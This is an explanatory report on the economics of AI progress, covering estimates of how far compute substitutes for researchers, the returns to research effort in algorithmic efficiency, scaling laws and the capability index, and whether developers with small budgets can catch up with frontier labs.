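Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at the labs themselves. They wanted to know whether AI systems that replace human researchers could speed up progress without more chips, but the number matters equally for labs that employ people. No lab had published an experiment on its mix of staff and chips, so they inferred σ from the choices labs made as prices changed. A lab that minimises its costs should follow this rule:

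ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Taking logarithms makes the relationship a straight line with slope σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

Their data have 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare each lab with itself over time, so that a lasting difference between, say, DeepMind and DeepSeek doesn't affect the result. They had to estimate every quantity in the rule:

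- Employees come from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages come from the accounts of DeepMind and, for 2016 to 2018, OpenAI. For other years and labs, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements and salary websites.
- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each lab was probably using that year, per arithmetic operation.
- Research compute is a third of the compute in the lab's known training runs, in every lab and every year. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

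Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used far more compute per employee. The rule gives σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute in their model with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. They did this because, as the largest models grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The price of one such experiment depends on the size of the largest models. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

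The two versions give different results because the relevant price fell in one and rose in the other. Suppose the price of an arithmetic operation halves while the largest training run grows fourfold. An experiment as large as that run then costs twice as much, even though raw compute is cheaper. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were choosing to replace staff with it, but if experiments were getting more expensive faster than wages rose, labs kept paying for them because their researchers couldn't do without them.

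The table shows how the two estimates held up when Whitfill and Wu changed the data or the method.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

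Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is generous to the first version. When they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls by two-thirds to 0.89. A value below 1 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes, but the margin of error includes 1. An estimate this sensitive to one price series doesn't provide much support for the view that chips can replace people.

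The second version looks more stable, partly because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, every lab can run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year, so one of the two inputs never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the one-third ratio is wrong as well. They imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final runs in 2024, Z.ai seven times and MiniMax between three and four. This error would change the constant in the rule but not the slope, unless the true ratio rose or fell as the labs grew, which would distort both estimates. No one has published figures for one lab over several years that could help check this.

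Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The data for the first are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely. The second version also has some outside support, because many algorithmic improvements help more in large runs than in small ones, and a lab can't find them with small experiments alone. However, Whitfill and Wu assume that labs' ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones stayed constant. If it improved, as it may have, labs needed fewer frontier-size experiments than the second version assumes.

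So σ could be anywhere from about zero to well above one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chips got steadily cheaper, models got steadily larger and staffs grew over the same decade, so data from four labs can't separate the effects of these trends. A few more years of the same trends wouldn't help much.

Experiments inside the labs would show whether researchers and compute are complements or substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give randomly chosen teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of experiment compute, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. The choice must be random because labs normally give extra chips to their most promising projects, which would do well anyway. Some teams would get twice the researchers, some twice the compute, some both, and some neither. If the inputs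 are strong complements, doubling either one alone should achieve little and doubling both should achieve a lot. If they are close substitutes, doubling either one should help, and the gain from doubling both should be no more than about the sum of the separate gains.

A trial like this would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. A lab could vary how much work AI assistants do instead of how much human researchers do. This is easier to adjust, but the result would then apply to assistants. The cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers know their own bottlenecks, but few have seen their staff or their compute double while the other stayed fixed, so their answers would be informed guesses.

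Even a full trial on individual teams would miss most of the duplicated work that appears when a lab doubles every team at once.

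## How much faster do AI algorithms improve when research effort grows?

Without such trials, researchers estimate the return on research effort by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grew over the same years. Both rates are hard to measure, and estimates of efficiency growth alone range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

The standard way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from image recognition, in which two researchers used the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as the benchmark. By 2019, a developer could match that accuracy with 1/44 of the compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months.

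Language models seldom reach exactly the same level as one another, so researchers have to fill in the gaps. Some plot the models that reached roughly the same score and draw a line through their falling compute. Others fit one equation to many models at once, relating performance, model size and date. Ho and colleagues did this, starting from a scaling law, an empirical rule for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow:

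prediction error = a / N^x + b / D^y

Here N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, x and y are constants. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms increase the effect of each setting and each word of text at a constant yearly rate. They estimated the two rates from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so multiplying the two gains gives the gain in compute efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

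This figure covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and work through problems.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a measure closer to practical work, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. To estimate how much of that growth came from compute, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in size and compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. One percent more compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 percent.

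At that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year to produce the trend. Training compute grew about fourfold, so algorithms account for the remaining 3.5-fold gain. The 95 percent interval runs from twofold to 37-fold, and the estimate assumes that two model families are typical of all the others.

The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. This can be much faster than the rate at which better algorithms push the frontier forward. The estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses only models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. Among these models, the compute used to reach a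 given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is a tenfold gain each year for the whole training process, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
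| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| MIRI | Record holders for low compute, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | – |
| Epoch AI | Whole training process, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Part of the spread comes from post-training. One estimate puts the gain from reasoning models as equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute, and the older data don't include this gain. Labs publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for post-training, so none of these studies fully captures progress in post-training.

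Small samples also make estimates unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through just those two models would show efficiency growing more than 200-million-fold a year.

Fitting an equation avoids such absurd results but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 equation treats all labs as having equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. If the labs with the best algorithms also tend to have the most compute, the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

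Cruder checks support a gain of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from comparisons like this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 result with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. The three sources use different evidence, so their agreement provides some support, although Amodei's guess comes without a calculation.

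### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r, the returns to research, is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works because, if effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Because growth compounds, the rates are calculated with natural logarithms, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

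Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the log of the threefold gain in pre-training efficiency by the log of the growth in research inputs. They assume that labs tripled both their staff and their experiment compute every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They leave out the compute that runs AI assistants, which was probably a small part of research spending in the years that the efficiency estimate covers.

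Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made the same calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, and staff a weight of one-third:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95

The weights have little effect on r here, because both inputs grew quickly. The estimate would be 0.85 with all the weight on compute and 1.3 with all of it on staff. The rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, r would be about 2. But the tenfold guess reflects recent progress, including reasoning models, and labs have also been using far more AI assistance in their research, so dividing recent progress by an older growth rate of effort would overstate r.

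The method also assumes that efficiency has settled into steady growth. Whitfill and colleagues argue that compute grows so quickly that any departure from the steady path should halve within months. The halving time depends on λ, the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research effort. If effort triples every year, a departure halves in about eight months at λ = 1 but takes about 19 months at λ = 0.4, the default in *GATE*. A burst of easy discoveries could therefore distort a ratio calculated from only three years of data.

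### Fitting the whole record

With a longer record, researchers can estimate r without assuming a steady path. They fit the idea production function to the whole history of effort and efficiency, and look for the values of λ and β that best explain it. (β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. Anyone can measure how much less computing time a newer version needs to play at the same strength. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. Fitting a smooth curve would make it look as if effort had suddenly become more productive, so they include random drift and occasional jumps in the equation, then find the parameters that make the observed record most likely. They estimate that r is about 0.8 for chess, and simply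 dividing the growth rates gives a figure that is too high.

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table lists them with the two estimates obtained by dividing growth rates.

| Field | What became more efficient | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training an image classifier | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
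| Reinforcement learning | Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Playing at a given strength | 0.8 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Language models, frontier labs | Pre-training, by dividing growth rates | 1.0 |
| Language models, OpenAI | Pre-training, by dividing growth rates | 0.95 |

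Eth and Davidson put the most weight on computer vision, because it resembles frontier AI more closely than the other fields with fitted estimates. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which means a lasting doubling of research effort would make algorithms anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. This range reflects only statistical uncertainty and assumes that the number of researchers in the field is the right measure of effort.

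Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models using published papers as the measure of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead, their estimate for language models was below 1.

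Like the records from other fields, these estimates constrain λ only weakly, because many pairs of λ and β fit steady growth equally well. *GATE*, for example, gets β by dividing its assumed λ by an r of 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues' software estimates.

### How much of the progress comes from bigger training runs?

Compute for the final training run grew about fourfold a year while research effort was also growing. If some algorithms work better at larger scale, a lab that adopted one and then only built bigger models would appear to make algorithmic progress every year. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic progress by that of research effort would count this as a result of research.

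In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the components was only 7.9 times as efficient as one built with the methods of 2012.

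Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they could not test well, such as better training data. The total improvement for small models was about 76-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000-fold over the same period.

Most of the difference may come from one design change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Until 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word after another. The Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, can relate every word in a passage to every other at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy score and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend continues, the Transformer's advantage would be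 352-fold at the scale of 2023's large training runs.

A second change that mattered more at larger scale came in 2022, when researchers showed that developers had been making models too big for the amount of training text. Correcting this contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. The other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's results show improvement of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale.

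The table shows r for each of these rates if research effort triples every year.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Frontier scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Frontier scale, as Cunningham and colleagues give it | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Pre-training trend (Ho and colleagues) | 3 | 1.0 |
| Time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5 | 1.1 |
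| Whole process, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10 | 2.1 |

The lowest figure is the best guide to what a lab would gain from more research if it could not build bigger models. The higher figures include gains that appear only as training runs grow. Those gains also depend on research, since researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the training runs to which they extend the curves, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the extrapolation. They also tuned the LSTMs less thoroughly than other researchers have tuned Transformers over the years. Their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

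Progress at a fixed, modest scale has also been faster than 1.5-fold a year on at least one measure. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Matching GPT-2 is a popular target, so developers may have found speedups that do not carry over to other models.

Better data could explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms. Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, exercises generated by other models and practice tasks aimed at particular skills. Gains from better data might need less compute than a new design, although the best data could also help large models most.

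Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that labs found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and searched accordingly. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for improvements that help at its own scale. If it found them at a similar rate, the low r for small models would understate what research can do without bigger training runs. Nobody has tested this at a frontier lab.

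*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab finding that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and confirm. A change that looks useless in a small model might be the best one available for a large model, and a lab without enough chips to test it at scale would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

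Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Their model fits the data from 2019 to 2025 as well as a model that gives researchers a large role, because staff and compute grew together.

### Whose research counts?

Estimates of r also depend on what researchers count as effort. Counting only papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of the network and came largely from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips misses the research from universities and rival labs that its researchers read.

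Counting more institutions' research effort usually makes r higher. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at the leading labs, so including universities lowers the growth rate of effort while the growth of efficiency stays the same. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reports that the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the long run. If research effort had grown at that rate, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 16. That figure is not credible, but there is no rule for exactly where to draw the boundary between OpenAI and the whole field.

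Leaving out research inputs can make estimates of r too high. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from big AI labs. If data spending has grown faster than the rest of the research budget and produced much of the measured progress, then research effort has grown faster than staff and compute have, and r is lower than estimates based on those two inputs.

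This problem is worse for a single lab. Suppose that half of a lab's algorithmic progress comes from its own research and half from ideas that others publish, and that both kinds of research triple every year. If the efficiency of its algorithms also triples every year, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1. But if this lab alone doubled its research effort, its algorithms would eventually be about 1.4 times as efficient as otherwise, not twice, because the r of 1 includes gains from other labs' ideas. OpenAI's 0.95 is therefore probably too high as a measure of what OpenAI gains by spending more on its own, and too low as a measure of what the field gains when everyone spends more.

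### What returns near 1 mean for a research budget

Suppose that r is 1 for a lab's own effort, that λ and β are both 0.5, and that the lab has been tripling its effort every year. It now doubles its effort and continues tripling it every year from that higher level. Its algorithms are then 38 percent more efficient after one year than they would have been, 63 percent after two years, and 93 percent after five. The advantage never exceeds 100 percent. On the ECI, where a doubling of effective compute is worth about 4.5 points, the lab gains about two points in the first year and a little over two more in all later years combined.

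A second doubling would add the same 4.5 points but cost twice as much as the first, and a third would cost four times as much. Each extra dollar therefore buys less capability as the budget grows, even though r has not fallen. The gain also depends heavily on the estimate of r. A lasting doubling of effort would eventually add less than 2 points if r is 0.4 and more than 9 if r is 2.1.

These figures assume that the lab doubles every research input. If it doubles only its staff, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate implies that its algorithms become about 1.24 times as efficient in the long run, compared with 1.93 times if it also doubles its compute. Even 1.24 may be too high if extra researchers can do little without more chips.

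At r = 1, a lab that triples its research effort every year gains about seven ECI points a year from better algorithms, for as long as it can keep tripling. If the growth slows to 1.7-fold a year, which is half as fast in logarithms, the yearly gain eventually falls to about 3.5 points, even though the lab is spending more than ever.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of such a slowdown from OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that training and experiment compute slow together. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Under the projected slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If human researchers also contribute and their numbers keep growing at the old rate, halving compute growth slows progress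 by about 45 percent rather than 50 percent. The forecast dates from November 2025 and leaves out any speed-up from AI systems that do research.

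## How much capability does more computing power buy?

Training compute is easier to study than algorithmic efficiency because researchers can keep the algorithms and data fixed, train the same kind of model at many sizes, and measure how much better the larger ones are. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's prediction error by less than the previous one did, but adds about the same number of points to its ECI score.

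### Prediction error falls towards a floor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers measure its prediction error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 15 percent would have a loss of 1.9. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

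In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Because compute is proportional to the product of the two, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

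They tested the rule outside the range of their experiments by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion settings. It used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion settings, but trained on four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the study's main results barely change across three versions of its model sizes, which differ by up to 15.2 percent.

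For a developer who follows this rule, the scaling law needs only one input:

loss = A / C^α + L₀

C is training compute in arithmetic operations, L₀ is the lowest possible loss (set by the unpredictability of text), and A and α (alpha) are constants. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. The table applies the paper's formula. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token.

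| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Drop from the row above | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.991 | – | 13.7% |
| 10^24 | 1.904 | 0.087 | 14.9% |
| 10^25 | 1.843 | 0.061 | 15.8% |
| 10^26 | 1.800 | 0.043 | 16.5% |
| 10^27 | 1.770 | 0.030 | 17.0% |
| Unlimited | 1.700 | – | 18.3% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the loss that remains above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations takes a thousand times as much extra compute as going from 10^23 to 10^24, but reduces the loss by about a third as much. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute.

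These constants describe one generation of algorithms and data. Better algorithms and data lower the loss at any given level of compute, and some improvements, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scale.

### The ECI rises by a steady amount

The ECI has no floor or ceiling of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve based on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The model scores 50 percent when the two are equal and close to full marks when its capability is far higher. Harder benchmarks can then measure further gains, so the scale can keep rising as long as people keep writing harder tests.

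Their method uses no information about compute, yet the capability estimates turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm. To measure the slope, they compared models within three families from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family shares its algorithms and data, so differences within it come mostly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute was 2.72 times as large. (That number, written e, is the base of natural logarithms, and economists and machine learning researchers use it as a standard step.)

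Their units are not ECI points, but two models appear on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and GPT-5 has 2.65, and Epoch AI set their ECI scores to 130 and 150. One unit therefore equals about 24 points, and the slope is about 4.0 points for each factor of e. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues found a yearly gain of 0.55 units at the frontier, which converts to 13 points, close to the 14 in Epoch AI's later data.

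This slope is well below the one Cunningham and colleagues use, which is about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took about ten times the compute of the version with 7 billion. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, the larger version is 15.2 points higher, which matches the steeper slope. In the same data, the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scores only 13.6 points higher than the version with 8 billion, despite taking about 50 times the compute, which fits a slope of 3.5.

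| Basis for the slope | Points per factor of e | Points for ten times the compute | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 6.5 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 2, smallest to largest | 6.6 | 15 | 13 |
| Average of three Llama families | 4.0 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest to largest | 3.5 | 8 | 7 |

Ten times the compute therefore raises capability by about as much as the frontier advances in seven months to a little over a year. The ECI scores of the small models are too uncertain to settle the matter. The 90 percent interval for the smallest Llama 2 model runs from 89 to 105, and the version with 34 billion parameters scores slightly below the one with 13 billion. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from compute than the older families, and they trust that estimate less.

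The last column also combines two periods. Meta released the Llama models between February 2023 and July 2024, and none of them is a reasoning model. The 14 points a year come from a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score of any model when it came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The earlier rate of 6 points a year comes from ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Nobody has published a slope for reasoning models, whose developers use a large and mostly undisclosed amount of compute for post-training.

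The overall pace of progress provides a rough check on the slope. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. A slope of 6.5 would then predict a gain of about 18 points a year, and a slope of 4.0 about 11. The observed gain of 14 points a year would require a slope of 5.2. This result depends on the inputs, especially the threefold efficiency gain, for which estimates vary widely.

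The lower slope makes research spending look less productive too. Doubling effective compute adds 4.5 points with a slope of 6.5 and 2.8 points with a slope of 4.0.

Epoch AI assumes an S-shaped curve when it calculates ECI scores, and a different curve would change the distances between models' scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method, so scores from before and after the change may differ slightly.

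### Can small budgets catch up?

If extra compute reduces loss by less and less, a developer with little money might eventually match one with far more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson simulate two developers who each start with $1,000 of training compute. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other increases its spending 3.57-fold every year, their estimate of growth for the largest models after removing the effect of cheaper chips.

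Each year, hardware delivers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient for both developers. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year without extra spending, while the large developer's grows 14-fold.

The difference between their losses first widens, then narrows. With the constants above, the formula gives a peak at 3.3 years, when the large developer is spending about 70 times as much and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years it is spending $336 million per model and its advantage has fallen to 0.09. After 15 years it is spending $195 billion for an advantage of 0.03. The timing of the peak depends on how fast the loss falls with compute. Using an older scaling law, in which α is only 0.057, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson put the peak at about ten years.

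A small difference in loss might still matter on other measures of capability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, follow an S-shaped curve as the loss falls, so the gap in scores between a large developer and a smaller one starts small, becomes large and then closes again. The large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

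They also calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell with 95 percent confidence which model predicts better. The answer is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives 13 tokens at the peak and about 80 after 15 years. They take the rising number as evidence of convergence, but 80 tokens is only a short paragraph, so the models would still be easy to tell apart in principle.

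People who only want to run a model, not train one, catch up faster. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest decline among several estimates. In their model, a user who can afford to run a model ten times as large gets the equivalent of a hundred times the training compute, because the amount of training text grows with model size.

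The data they collected support this second claim better than the first. On a leaderboard of commercial models, those priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens got much closer to the best models at any price. To study the effect of training budgets, they had to use model size as a stand-in for compute, and the gap between small and large models appeared constant or growing. On a harder version of MMLU, the gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, while their simulation had put the peak for models with 7 billion parameters at around 2027.

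The argument also covers only models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, so its prediction error on ordinary text would be a poor guide to what it can do. Labs now train most of their leading models partly in this way.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

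A year later, the same research group narrowed its conclusion. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that convergence depends on the measure. They consider two developers whose effective compute grows by constant factors, a for the smaller and b for the larger, with b greater than a. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers' scores eventually shrinks to zero for any such a and b, and "mighty" if it does not.

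Any measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score. Both developers approach the same limit, and the leader only gets there sooner. This applies to a test marked out of 100 and also to the loss, which has a lower limit instead of an upper one.

Without an upper limit, the result depends on how fast the score rises with compute. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A score that rises exactly that fast leaves a constant gap in the long run. Well-behaved measures that rise more slowly converge, and faster ones leave a lasting gap that may keep growing. For example, if a score rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap after t years is:

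gap = slope × t × (ln b − ln a)

The ECI rises in this way, so the gap between two developers' scores widens by the same amount every year. In the simulation with two developers, ln b − ln a is 1.27. With a slope between 4.0 and 6.5, the large developer's lead grows by 5 to 8 ECI points a year, even while the difference in their losses shrinks. After ten years the gap is at least 51 points, compared with 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

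The same ability can be measured on a scale that has a maximum or on one that doesn't. On METR's software tasks, for example, one measure is a model's success rate on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Another is how long a task can take a skilled person if the model is to complete it half the time, and that length has no maximum.

Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier model with a model whose developer spends each year what GPT-4's developer spent in March 2023. They assume that frontier budgets triple every year and that everyone shares improvements in hardware and algorithms. Under these assumptions, the small-budget model follows the same path as the frontier at 55 percent of the speed. The table uses their constants.

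| March | Task length at 50% success, frontier | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2029 | 120 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

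On one-hour tasks, the frontier's advantage peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 and nearly disappears by 2033. On four-hour tasks, it peaks about a year later, at 47 points. Measured by task length, the frontier model is 3 times ahead in 2025 and more than 200 times ahead in 2033. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and assume that task length doubles every seven months, which is slower than its recent growth.

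A simple model of errors explains why both columns can be right. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and an AI system must get all of them right but fails each one with a small probability. The number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by that probability. An error rate of 1 percent per step gives 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent raises accuracy per step by only half a percentage point, but it doubles the number of steps to 138.

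Which measure matters depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe an engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours. This engineer will soon see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep seeing a difference. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer helps anyone whose only goal is to beat people. It still helps players who compete against other engines, because a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

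The same distinction applies to dangerous abilities. If harm requires only a model that can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, developers with fixed budgets will eventually build one, and limits on compute only delay them. But if attackers and defenders compete directly, a small advantage may decide the outcome at any date, even if their scores are converging.

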